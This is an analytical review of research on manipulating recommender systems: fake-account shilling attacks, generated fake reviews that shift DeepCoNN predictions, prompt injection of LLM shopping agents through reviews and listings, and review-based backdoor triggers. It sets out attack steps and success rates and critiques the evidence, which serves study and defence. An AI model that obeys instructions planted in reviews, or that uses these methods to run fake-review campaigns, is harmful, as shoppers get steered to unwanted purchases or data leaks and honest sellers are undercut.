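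These tests suggest that choosing the right kind of substitute model matters more than having complete data. But two studies aren't enough to establish this, and the Amazon result is odd. Matrix factorisation gave the target a hit ratio of 0.01% before the attack, and about 51 fake accounts were enough to get it recommended to two-fifths of users. Fang and colleagues suggest that matrix factorisation works poorly when ratings are so scarce, and that the attack made the target one of the few items with many ratings.

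### A second item as a bridge

In *IndirectAD*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (November 2025) tried to make attacks work with far fewer fake accounts. Earlier methods generally needed fake accounts to make up 1% of users, which they argue is unrealistic on a site with millions of customers. Their attack therefore also promotes a second item that the intended users are more likely to accept, and ties the target product to it. In their example, the target is a hat with a political slogan and the second item is a plain headband. The recommender may well show the headband to users who would never be shown the hat, and if the fake accounts have bought both, it learns that the two go together.

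The paper calls the second item a "trigger item" because backdoor attacks inspired the idea. "Bridge item" describes it better because, unlike a backdoor, the attack doesn't need anything to activate it after training. The attack is closer to the shared-buyers example, where P brought T to the attention of P's customers, except that IndirectAD searches for the best P and also promotes it.

The attack has four steps:

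1. Train a substitute model on part of the data. In the experiments this was half of the dataset, and the substitute used matrix factorisation.
2. For every candidate bridge, take one step of optimisation towards promoting it and measure the improvement. The item that improves most becomes the bridge.
3. Create fake profiles that all contain both the bridge and the target, with random purchases as fillers.
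4. Adjust the profiles by optimisation, giving equal weight to the promotion of the two items and keeping the pair in every profile.

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested this on Amazon Books, Amazon Arts, the games platform Steam and MovieLens-1M. They attacked three recommenders: WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, and two neural networks called ItemAE and Mult-VAE. The fake accounts made up 0.1% or 0.05% of users, which is only six or three accounts on MovieLens-1M.

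The results are clearest on Amazon Books, where the attack targeted one group of users with similar tastes. The table shows HR@20 within that group, which was zero for all three recommenders before the attack.

| | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, 0.1% fake users | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| IndirectAD, 0.1% fake users | 1.14% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Earlier attack, 0.05% fake users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
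| IndirectAD, 0.05% fake users | 0.38% | 0.10% | 0.48% |

The attack was less effective against a random third of all users, probably because no single item appeals to most of such a mixed group. With 0.1% fake accounts, the hit ratio was between 0.28% and 0.50%. With 0.05%, it fell to 0.01% for WRMF and 0.02% for ItemAE, but was still 0.33% for Mult-VAE.

Much of the gain seems to come from the bridge itself. When the researchers chose it by a simpler rule, picking an item that ranked much higher with the target group than with everyone else, the attack with 0.1% fake accounts still achieved 0.26% to 0.53%. That is less than it achieved with the optimised choice but well above the earlier attack's result.

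These small figures probably rest on small counts, since every non-zero figure in the table is a whole multiple of 1 in 1,050. If so, the best result is 12 hits in 1,050 chances, and the earlier attack's only success is a single hit. A difference of 12 to 0 is unlikely to be luck, but a difference of 1 to 0 means little, and so does the exact ratio between the two methods.

The other datasets provide weaker evidence. On Steam, every hit ratio was below 1%. On MovieLens-1M, hit ratios were between about 5% and 7% with or without an attack, and IndirectAD did not beat the earlier method against ItemAE. The paper does show that a bridge can get some recommendations when a direct attack with the same number of accounts gets almost none. It doesn't establish whether those few recommendations would be worth a seller's effort.

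### From small datasets to large shops

Nearly all of these experiments used public datasets with a few hundred to a few thousand users, while large shops have many millions. The most obvious problem is the number of accounts, but small datasets also differ from large shops in other ways, not all of which make the attack look easier than it is.

A product is harder to push into the top ten of a larger catalogue because it has to overtake more rivals. A film picked at random from the 1,682 in MovieLens-100K has about a 0.6% chance of being in a random top ten. In a shop with ten million products, the chance is one in a million, and sellers may also be promoting many of the rivals.

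Fang and colleagues found the Amazon data much easier to attack than MovieLens, and they suspect this is because it is sparser. Its products had 4.5 ratings on average, so 51 fake five-star ratings outnumbered the genuine ones by more than ten to one. Large shops normally have sparse data, especially for new products, so they may well have the same weakness.

Researchers also filter out users and items with few interactions. Huang and colleagues set the minimum at ten for Last.fm users and artists, and Wang, Mao and colleagues set it at five for Amazon users and products. This makes training more stable, but it leaves out the newest products, which have the most to gain from an attack. Researchers also test attacks on one algorithm at a time, while a real shop may combine several and add its own rules, such as a minimum number of views.

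The size of the shop may matter much less for lists of related products. To appear beside P, the target only has to score higher than the other products associated with P. The formula in the shared-buyers example has no term for the total number of customers, so thirty accounts would lift T above Q in a shop with 5,000 customers or 50 million, as long as the buyers of P, Q and T were the same in both.

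Yang and colleagues tested fake visits on five live sites, YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and reported that all were vulnerable. On YouTube, they used one computer to promote 20 videos over three weeks. On average, each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. YouTube was already very large, so size alone did not protect it. But the experiment is almost a decade old, and it used automated page visits, which required no purchases or ratings. A similar attack through reviews would need accounts that can post them and, in a shop that counts only purchases, money to buy each product.

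## Can the wording of one fake review change a recommendation?

Promoting a product through ratings alone usually takes many fake accounts, because each account adds only one rating for the product. If the recommender reads review text when it generates recommendations, a single fake review may be enough.

### How review text becomes a predicted rating

The wording of one fake review can change a recommendation made by DeepCoNN, a two-network model that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2017. To predict how a customer will rate a kettle, DeepCoNN joins all the kettle's reviews into one document. It then replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings.

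A set of filters slides along this document. Each filter covers a few neighbouring words at a time and produces a number, which is high when the words match a pattern the filter learned in training. One filter might respond to phrases about good quality and another to complaints about noise, although nobody assigns these roles and many filters have no such clear meaning. The network keeps only the highest number each filter produces across the document, a step called max pooling. A further layer combines these numbers into the kettle's vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

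Max pooling can give a single review a lot of influence. Suppose a filter's highest value across the kettle's 200 reviews is 1.4. If a new review contains a phrase that scores 2.0, the filter's output becomes 2.0. The 200 older reviews don't dilute that value the way they would dilute a new star rating in an average. But if the new review's highest-scoring phrase scores 1.3, the output doesn't change.

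A second network processes the customer's own reviews in the same way. DeepCoNN joins the two vectors into one list, z, and calculates

predicted rating = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩zᵢzⱼ

Here w₀ is a starting value. The first sum gives each number in the list its own weight, and the second adds a term for each pair of numbers, weighted by the learned value ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. When a new review changes the kettle's part of the list, the first sum changes by the same amount for every customer. The total changes more for some customers than for others because the second sum pairs the kettle's numbers with each customer's.

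### A program that learns to write effective reviews

Chiang and colleagues built a program, the Attack Review Generator, to find wording that raises these predictions. They describe it as the first attack on review-based recommenders to generate new reviews.

They started from BART, a language model that takes in one text and produces another. They first taught it to write ordinary reviews by hiding one of a product's reviews and having the model reconstruct it from the others. Then they used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score had three parts with equal weight:

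reward = prediction shift + fluency + relevance

The prediction shift was an average over users who had not rated the product. The researchers measured fluency as the inverse of perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model trained on real reviews. They measured relevance by how much the wording overlapped with the product's genuine reviews. A separate part of the training encouraged concrete details, such as whether the product was sturdy or easy to set up.

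Chiang and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the generator has no access to the recommender's code or parameters. But the generator does receive the recommender's predicted ratings for many users after each trial review. A real shop shows customers a list of products rather than exact predictions, and it probably wouldn't let an outsider add and remove thousands of test reviews. So a real attacker would probably have to train the generator on a substitute recommender. The study's results are for the same recommender the generator trained against, so they don't show how well the reviews would work on a different one.

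The researchers attacked three simulated recommenders. DeepCoNN uses only review text. The other two, NRCMA and RMG, also use an identity vector for each user and product, which they learn in training. The data came from three Amazon categories and from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. In each test, the researchers chose 500 items and measured the effect of adding one review to each. For comparison, they also tried adding a copy of one of the item's genuine five-star reviews. The table shows the average prediction shift in stars:

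| Recommender and added review | Musical instruments | Video games | Office products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN, copied | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| DeepCoNN, generated | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.290 | 0.228 |
| NRCMA, copied | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| NRCMA, generated | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| RMG, copied | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| RMG, generated | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.079 |

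The identity vectors probably explain most of the difference between DeepCoNN and the other two, because a new review can't change them until the shop retrains the model. This makes the recommender harder to manipulate, but also slower to react when honest reviewers report a serious defect.

Two older methods that alter an existing review had smaller effects. HotFlip, which replaces individual words, shifted DeepCoNN's predictions for musical instruments by 0.035 stars. TextBugger, which also alters individual characters, shifted them by 0.017. The paper claims that the generator's effect on DeepCoNN was at least 15 times TextBugger's. This is true for the Amazon categories, but on Yelp the paper's figures are 0.228 and 0.022, a ratio of about ten.

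### Particular words or a good opinion?

A generated review moved DeepCoNN's predictions for musical instruments 30 times as far as a copied five-star review, although both were equally favourable. Chiang and colleagues explain that a review can be very positive without containing the words that affect the model most. This suggests that DeepCoNN responds more to particular words than to the opinion they express.

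The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the copied review came from the same product's page and was already in DeepCoNN's input. With max pooling, a second copy can't raise any filter's highest value, except perhaps where two reviews join or where a length limit had cut off the original. Any duplicate should therefore produce a shift close to zero. A new five-star review written by a person would have been a better comparison.

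Better evidence comes from versions of the generator that left out parts of the training. These are the results for DeepCoNN and musical instruments, where genuine reviews had a perplexity of 6.9:

| What the training rewarded | Prediction shift | Perplexity | Typical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction shift only | 0.670 | 150 | A string of praise words, without sentences |
| Also fluency | 0.619 | 6.9 | Readable praise that would suit any product |
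| Also relevance | 0.391 | 8.3 | Praise that mentions the product |
| Also concrete details | 0.363 | 7.0 | Praise with some reasons |

All four kinds of review are entirely favourable, but their effects differ widely. Reviews that repeated words such as "perfect" and "love" caused the largest shift, though a human reader would probably dismiss them as nonsense. The effect fell as more of the text described the product.

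Making fake reviews readable weakens the attack more on some datasets than on others. For musical instruments, rewarding fluency reduced the shift only from 0.670 to 0.619. On Yelp, a string of praise words raised DeepCoNN's predictions by 1.22 stars, but the fluent version raised them by only 0.21. Training the recommenders on generated reviews removed most of the effect and barely changed their ordinary accuracy, which suggests that they didn't need to rely so heavily on those words.

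The researchers asked 53 people from their university, 12 of whom had research experience in language processing or deep learning, to rate reviews of six products from each domain on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated reviews scored 4.03 for fluency and 3.98 for informativeness, compared with 4.00 and 3.47 for the copied genuine reviews. Many genuine reviews are short and vague, while the generator could combine details from several of them.

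The survey didn't ask participants which reviews they thought were fake. A classifier for text from GPT-2, an early language model, judged only 16.8% of the reviews aimed at DeepCoNN to be human-written, compared with 45% and 42% for the other two recommenders. The reviews with the largest effect on ratings were therefore also the easiest to flag. But the classifier judged only 68.6% of genuine reviews to be human-written, so a shop that relied on it would have rejected almost a third of them.

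### What a fraction of a star does to a ranking

Chiang and colleagues measured predicted ratings but not the order of products, which also depends on how close together the predictions are.

Suppose a shop ranks 1,000 kettles for one customer. Their predicted ratings form a bell curve around 4.2 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The next table shows what would happen to an average kettle and to a fairly good one if its prediction rose by 0.09 stars, as with RMG, or by 0.36, as with DeepCoNN:

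| Place before the fake review | After a rise of 0.09 stars | After a rise of 0.36 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 500th | 382nd | 115th |
| 91st | 51st | 6th |

Only one of these four changes puts the kettle in the top ten. But if the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.15, a rise of 0.36 would lift even the average kettle to about 8th place. Predictions may well be this close together in a category where most products have good reviews. A shift of 0.09 could still matter for a product that is already near the top.

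Because DeepCoNN's formula includes pair terms, a review that raises predictions by 0.36 stars on average may raise them much more for some customers than for others. A seller would benefit most if the largest increases went to customers for whom the kettle was already close to the top ten.

### When a language model reads the reviews

DeepCoNN can only convert a review into numbers. Newer shopping assistants pass text to a large language model, which can also follow instructions. One such assistant is Amazon's Rufus, which the company renamed Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. Amazon says it draws on customer reviews, the product catalogue, customers' questions and answers, and information from the web.

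This allows prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a language model processes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how it could work against a simple assistant that looks up a type of product, such as toasters, and summarises the pros and cons reviewers mention. If the assistant puts the raw reviews into the model's prompt, an attacker can post a review containing an instruction to recommend a different product.

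A fake review could then affect products other than the one it appears under. In DeepCoNN, a new review of a kettle changes the vectors for the kettle and the reviewer's account. But if a language model compares ten kettles in a single prompt, an instruction in one review could change its assessment of all ten.

Tests show that language models do follow such instructions. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called StakeBench around a working copy of an online shop. Two browser-controlling agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, did the shopping, each with GPT-5 and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models have since had successors. In the main tests, the attacker could change only reviews, their ratings and product information, which a reviewer or seller controls. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker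 wanted.

These attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. These figures cover many goals, including unwanted purchases, leaks of personal data and cancelled orders, and combine reviews with text from sellers, so they don't show how often a fake review would get a product recommended. Attacks that harmed sellers were the most likely to succeed. Those that harmed users succeeded in about half of runs, and the agent usually still completed the original task, so a customer who asked for a kettle might receive one and notice nothing wrong.

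### Getting the text to the model

An instruction has no effect if the model never receives it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can It Reach the Generator?* that earlier tests of attacks on product recommendations always gave the model the altered text. The strongest attacks in those tests succeeded around 80% of the time.

The researchers instead built a full system in which a search selected ten products, a language model reordered them and kept the first five, and the same model then recommended three. They altered the titles and bullet points of Amazon product listings and repeated the search each time. The changes often made a listing a worse match for the customer's query. Among products that the model had originally placed tenth, those with a blunt instruction added to the listing were still selected in only 50.5% of cases with keyword search and 68% with a search based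 on meaning. With added text in the style of a review, the figures were 89.5% and 95%.

Over the whole process, attacks that used character strings computed from the model's internal workings succeeded less than 2% of the time. Other attacks weakened less, with the success rate of the effective ones falling by an average of 13.8%. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small language model known to be easy to manipulate, so the results may overstate the danger to a shop with a stronger model.

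Customer reviews would be filtered differently. A shop may not use them in product search, but its assistant still has to choose which ones to read. In the Amazon data that Zheng and colleagues used, reviews averaged about 117 words, so 5,000 reviews of a kettle would come to nearly 600,000 words. An assistant that reads only a sample could easily miss one fake review, but if a new product had only four reviews, it could read them all, including the fake one.

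A fake review doesn't have to contain an instruction. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) studies an attacker who posts fake reviews on public platforms and relies on an assistant's reasoning to turn them into a recommendation. The paper counts the attack as successful only if the assistant chooses the attacker's listing instead of the one it would otherwise have chosen. Star ratings can influence assistants too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts had large and predictable effects on what AI shoppers chose.

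Ordinary claims may work better than instructions to the model. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) edited one of several web pages that two Claude models received when recommending businesses. The business being promoted reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and statements about its ranking were generally more effective than instructions. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had up to 20 attempts in each trial and knew that the model would receive the edited page. A web page also gives an attacker more room than a customer review.

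### Instructions that hurt the brand

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, cites a Microsoft report that found 31 companies in 14 industries had already tried to influence assistants with hidden instructions, through links rather than reviews. Paeng's own experiments suggest that such instructions can backfire.

Paeng gave language models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked them for a ranking. The documents came from blog reviews, expert reviews and product pages. Four of them covered the target brand, Edifier, and he altered only one of these. In one version he added hidden instructions, which made the document about 10% longer. Another version had no instructions but used persuasive language, such as emotional stories and unsupported claims to be the best. A third combined the two and made the document about three times as long. The figures show how often the target product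 was among the model's top two:

| Model | Original | Persuasion only | Instructions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instructions helped the product with GPT-4o-mini, and the effect was in the same direction with three newer GPT models. With Sonnet and Opus, the instructions made the product much less likely to be recommended. Both models ranked other products higher without refusing to answer or objecting to the document, so a seller who saw only the answers might not realise that the instructions were the cause.

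Paeng tested whether the models had simply ignored the altered document, leaving them with less good material about Edifier, by replacing it with a review of another brand. Opus then put the Edifier earbuds in its top two in 28% of runs, compared with 8% when the document contained instructions and 0% in the combined version. The instructions therefore seem to have made Opus discount the brand's three unaltered documents as well. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet, whose rate was 8% both without the document and with the instructions, as expected if it had ignored the document.

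Paeng repeated the combined version with Apple and Samsung earbuds. Opus's recommendation rate fell by 34 percentage points for Apple and 14 for Samsung. Sonnet's fell by 14 points for Apple but rose by 12 for Samsung. Only the fall for Apple with Opus was statistically significant, so the effect may depend heavily on the brand.

He attributes the effect to safety training, which may have taught the models to treat text that looks like an injected instruction as a threat. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The GPT and Claude models differ in many other ways, and Haiku, from the same family as Sonnet and Opus, didn't show the effect.

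Paeng also raises the possibility of a reverse attack, in which someone plants instructions in a document about a competitor to bias the model against that competitor's brand. In a shop, a review is the easiest text for an outsider to add to a rival's page. Paeng's experiment doesn't show that a short customer review would be enough, since he altered one of only four documents about the brand and gave the models all four. If one were enough, sellers would have a new reason to post reviews of their rivals' products.

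## Does adding written reviews make fake accounts more effective?

Some attacks use fake accounts that post both ratings and written reviews, all of which enter the recommender's training data. These attacks have produced some of the highest hit ratios in the literature, but it is hard to tell how much the reviews contributed, because several of the recommenders they manipulated don't use text.

### From R-Trojan to RAGAN

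Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced R-Trojan in *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems*. They believe it was the first attack to use reviews in designing fake profiles. R-Trojan models each fake profile on a genuine customer's. It is more likely to choose customers who have rated many products, including some similar to the target but not the target itself. To promote a guitar stand, for example, it would copy a guitarist rather than a drummer. The fake account keeps a few of that customer's products as fillers and gives the target five stars. GPT-2, further trained on real reviews, then writes a review to match each rating.

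A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, kept most of this design but replaced GPT-2 with the more capable Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their attack, RAGAN, repeats five steps:

1. A neural network, the generator, takes in the genuine customer's ratings and tries to reproduce them. The fake account keeps the products whose reproduced ratings are closest to the real ones. On the musical instruments data, each account ends up with about six fillers and the target.
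2. Gemini writes a review for each rating, using three genuine reviews of the same or similar products as examples.
3. A substitute recommender trains on the genuine and fake data together, then predicts which products genuine users would see. This model, DeepCoNN++, adds identity vectors for users and products to DeepCoNN's analysis of review text.
4. A detector trains to distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones by their ratings and text.
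5. The generator adjusts its parameters to promote the target more and to make the fake accounts harder for the detector to recognise. The two goals have equal weight.

For the first goal, the generator tries to reduce

promotion loss = log(1 + Σ (eᵃ − eᵗ))

where a is the substitute's score for a product in a genuine user's top ten, t is its score for the target, and the sum covers all ten products for every user who hasn't rated the target. If a product in the top ten scores 0.9 and the target scores 0.4, the pair adds 0.97 to the sum. Raising the target's score to 0.8 reduces that to 0.23.

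Only RAGAN's generator, which chooses the products and ratings, learns from this feedback. Gemini then writes reviews to go with those choices. Its parameters stay fixed, so unlike the generator built by Chiang and colleagues, it never learns which words raise a prediction.

### How far the target rose

Yang and colleagues tested both attacks against DeepCoNN, which neither attack had used as its substitute. The target's hit ratio was zero on all three datasets before the attack. The table shows HR@10 afterwards, by the number of fake accounts as a share of genuine users:

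| Dataset | Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments (1,429 users) | R-Trojan | 12.2% | 19.2% | 39.9% |
| | RAGAN | 33.2% | 40.5% | 56.2% |
| Automotive products (2,928 users) | R-Trojan | 8.1% | 12.3% | 27.6% |
| | RAGAN | 17.8% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| Yelp (1,599 users) | R-Trojan | 5.5% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| | RAGAN | 8.4% | 11.6% | 26.0% |

On musical instruments, the smallest attack used about seven accounts and put the target in the top ten for a third of users, though usually near the bottom. The researchers also reported NDCG@10, which scores each appearance by its position, giving 1 for first place, 0.30 for ninth and 0.29 for tenth. The average score per appearance was 0.293, so the target must nearly always have been ninth or tenth. The same is true of RAGAN's 0.5% and 1% attacks on the other two datasets. A customer who looks only at the first five suggestions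 would rarely have seen the target.

These results don't show what the text contributed, because Yang and colleagues did not test any attack without text against DeepCoNN or repeat their own attack with blank reviews.

The tests on three recommenders that use no reviews did include attacks without text. Against WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, on the musical instruments dataset with 3% fake accounts, RAGAN reached a hit ratio of 63%. R-Trojan reached 55%, the best attack without text 48%, and the simple random attack 26%. There is no figure for WRMF before the attack, so the size of the rise is unknown. RAGAN also came first and R-Trojan second on the other two datasets and against the other two recommenders, NCF, a neural network, and LightGCN, a graph-based model.

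### How reviews could affect a model that never reads them

WRMF received even less information than star ratings. Before training the recommenders, the researchers reduced each fake account's ratings to a record of which products it had rated, so a three-star filler rating counted the same as a five-star one. Deleting all the fake written reviews at that point would not have changed WRMF's recommendations.

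The reviews could therefore make a difference only at an earlier stage, when the generator was choosing fillers. Suppose RAGAN is choosing between a guitar strap and a microphone cable as a filler for an account promoting the guitar stand. Few customers have bought either, so it is hard to tell from the ratings which would reach more potential buyers. But many reviews of the strap mention acoustic guitars, as do reviews by customers who have bought strings and tuners. A substitute that uses reviews can represent these customers as having similar interests and predict that the strap would help the stand reach them. If the real purchase data contains the same pattern, the strap will also work better against matrix factorisation.

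Yang and colleagues give much the same reason for their choice of substitute. They argue that reviews describe customers and products in more detail than ratings do, which makes the substitute's feedback more accurate when the attacker has little data. The same idea applies to other kinds of information. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, extended Leg-UP, a ratings-only attack, to use such information as well. But they studied recommenders that also use it, so their attack doesn't address recommenders that ignore it.

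If this explanation is right, the fake reviews matter less than the genuine ones. An attacker could use genuine reviews to choose the filler items, then post ratings without written reviews.

### Better information or a better optimiser?

Neither paper tests whether text itself makes the attack more effective. Such a test would run RAGAN twice, once with a substitute that uses reviews and once with one that uses only ratings, and keep everything else the same. In the RAGAN paper, Yang and colleagues say that their earlier work established the value of reviews, but that work compared the complete R-Trojan with attacks that differed from it in several ways. For example, Leg-UP picks the genuine customers it copies at random, while R-Trojan selects active customers who have already rated similar products. That could make R-Trojan more effective even without any text.

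The RAGAN paper does include tests that removed other parts of the attack. This table compares them with the complete attacks, using HR@10 with 3% fake accounts against the recommenders that ignore text:

| Recommender and dataset | Best attack without text | R-Trojan | RAGAN without substitute | RAGAN without example reviews | Complete RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, musical instruments | 48.0% | 55.3% | 46.7% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
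| NCF, musical instruments | 27.1% | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 42.1% |
| LightGCN, musical instruments | 15.1% | 18.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 25.7% |
| WRMF, Yelp | 14.6% | 18.5% | 12.8% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| NCF, Yelp | 13.3% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 20.4% |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 6.0% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 13.1% |

RAGAN's advantage over attacks without text depends on the substitute's feedback. Without that feedback, RAGAN still generated reviews but lost its advantage in five of the six tests. A substitute that used only ratings might have provided equally useful feedback.

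The version without example reviews is better evidence that text matters. The researchers changed only the instructions for writing reviews, and the hit ratio fell in all six tests, even though none of these recommenders could process review text. The change must have affected which products the fake accounts rated. The examples may have led Gemini to describe the products in more detail, giving the substitute more to learn from.

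The six falls are less convincing than they sound because the researchers probably used one set of fake profiles per dataset against all the recommenders, which would mean only two separate tests. They also don't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the attack. Training a generator against a detector can be unstable, so some of the difference could be chance.

RAGAN without example reviews did about as well as R-Trojan, although Gemini wrote far more coherent reviews for RAGAN than GPT-2 did for R-Trojan. In one R-Trojan review, the reviewer complains that earlier guitar stands weren't black, wishes for a non-skid coating and then says "I'm glad I did". Better writing alone seems to have made little difference to the recommendations.

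Attackers may not need complete data for this method. With half of the interaction records, RAGAN reached 57.8% against WRMF on musical instruments, while the best attack without text reached 48.0% with all of the records.

The two papers don't independently confirm each other. Their research teams overlap, and their results for the ten earlier attacks, including R-Trojan, are identical to four decimal places, so the later paper probably reused them. This may not matter much here, because the researchers kept the same datasets and preparation. But Sachdeva and McAuley (2020), in *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, found that researchers in this field had copied results between papers even when the experimental settings had changed. In their own experiments, advanced recommenders that used reviews often failed to beat simpler ones.

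Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, found a similar problem on the same musical instruments dataset. DeepCoNN's predicted ratings were off by an average of 1.19 stars, and removing all the review text reduced the error by 0.51. Two newer models performed about equally well with and without text. Tan and colleagues suggest that DeepCoNN may be too sensitive to irrelevant text, or that shortening the reviews may have removed important information. Their test measured rating predictions rather than top-ten lists, so it doesn't invalidate RAGAN's results. But since genuine reviews made DeepCoNN's predictions so much worse, it may also be unusually easy to manipulate with fake ones.

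Reviews do help some recommenders. In *Two-Sided State-Space Models for Sequential Recommendation with Non-Random Multimodal Review Feedback* (2026), removing all text from a model for Amazon toys and games reduced its top-20 recall from 16.8% to 15.8%. A substitute model of this kind might learn something useful from reviews, but nobody appears to have tried one in an attack like RAGAN.

### Agent4SR

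Agent4SR, the attack in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play each fake customer. It needs no substitute recommender or existing ratings. The model first works out who might buy the target product from its title and category, and invents a suitable personality. The recommender then shows the agent several batches of products. The agent picks the ones its character would like, then rates and reviews them, with access to a memory of its earlier ratings and reviews.

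Agent4SR also mentions features of the target in reviews of other products. If the target is a large, immersive gaming monitor, a review of a game controller might call the controller immersive too. A recommender that uses review text may then predict that customers interested in the controller would also like the monitor.

The tests of Agent4SR covered Amazon books, automotive products and pet supplies, with ten randomly chosen targets per dataset and fake accounts equal to 5% of genuine users. Against two recommenders that used only ratings, Agent4SR had the highest hit ratio in five of six tests. In those five, its hit ratio ranged from barely higher than that of simple attacks (18.91% against 18.86%) to nearly double (6.2% against 3.2%). In the sixth, on pet supplies, a simple attack reached 11.6% and Agent4SR 9.3%. The attacks compared with Agent4SR all followed fixed recipes, so the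 tests don't show how it compares with optimised attacks that use no text.

The hit ratios were much lower against two recommenders that combined reviews with identity vectors. On books, Agent4SR reached 1.12% against the one that combined them early in processing and 0.63% against the one that combined them later. At the higher ratio, roughly 170 fake accounts got each target recommended to about 39 genuine users.

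But these tests, unlike the RAGAN experiments, separate the effect of the text from the effect of the ratings. The researchers tested six simple rating attacks, both with random numbers that had the same statistical distribution as real review data and with reviews written by R-Trojan's method. Written reviews raised the hit ratio in 34 of 36 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. The median rise was less than 0.06 percentage points, or about two customers in the books dataset.

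R-Trojan's reviews had a consistent but very small effect when researchers used them without its method of choosing products. This makes it more likely that most of R-Trojan's success came from its choice of products, although the reviews may have contributed more in the original experiments, which used different recommenders and datasets.

The researchers also removed parts of Agent4SR to see how the hit ratio on books changed:

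| Version | Early combination | Late combination |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 1.12% | 0.63% |
| Ordinary reviews, without the target's features | 0.78% | 0.56% |
| Random numbers instead of reviews | 0.72% | 0.58% |
| Random personality instead of one suited to the target | 0.78% | 0.44% |

Ordinary reviews were hardly better than random numbers against the first recommender and slightly worse against the second. Nearly all the benefit of text came from mentioning the target's features in reviews of other products. Giving the agent a suitable personality, which affects both the products it chooses and what it writes, helped about as much as those mentions against the first recommender and more against the second. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, since 0.05 percentage points is again about two customers.

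### Can detectors find these accounts?

Adding text also gives a platform more evidence to examine, but none of these studies properly tested whether that makes fake accounts easier to detect. The R-Trojan and RAGAN papers plotted genuine and fake accounts and showed that they overlapped, but they used the same detector that the generator had trained to fool. RAGAN's reviews also scored as more natural than R-Trojan's on a measure of how predictable the text was to GPT-Neo, a language model. Neither result shows how many fake accounts would be missed by a detector that the generator hadn't trained against.

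In tests, two existing detectors were worse at finding Agent4SR's fake accounts than those of the other attacks. However, most detectors of this kind examine ratings, and the paper leaves open whether a platform could recognise the reviews as machine-written.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for AgentSA, an attack that, like Agent4SR, assigns a language-model agent to each fake account. Five detectors, tested on five datasets, had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.93 against AgentSA. F1 combines the share of fake accounts a detector finds with the share of the accounts it flags that are fake, and a perfect score is 1. Two of the detectors found AgentSA's accounts more easily than those of PoisonRec, an older attack that doesn't use a language model.

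AgentSA was slightly better at promotion than PoisonRec, with a higher hit ratio in eight of ten tests, but never by more than 0.17 percentage points. In one of the other two tests, against matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K, AgentSA raised the hit ratio from 0.18% to 1.27%, compared with 1.34% for PoisonRec. Nguyen and colleagues' own attack reached 4.0% in the same test without any written reviews. It coordinated its fake accounts and adjusted their ratings in response to the recommendations they received.

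## How can a keyword in reviews become a hidden trigger?

Unlike a promotion attack, a keyword backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. An attacker plants one by posting reviews that always pair the keyword with the same outcome, so the model learns to predict that outcome whenever the word appears.

Models pick up shortcuts like this even without an attacker. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, words such as "nobody" and "never" appeared mostly in contradictions, so the models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever one of these words appeared. A backdoor is the same kind of false association, but an attacker creates it deliberately and chooses the word.

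Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the association, so a tester would have to guess the trigger to find it, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out.

### A complaint with five stars

The strongest poisoned examples combine an input with a false label. A reviewer can supply both, for example by writing that a kettle leaks and then giving it five stars. A model trained on pairs of review text and star ratings will treat five stars as the correct answer for that complaint.

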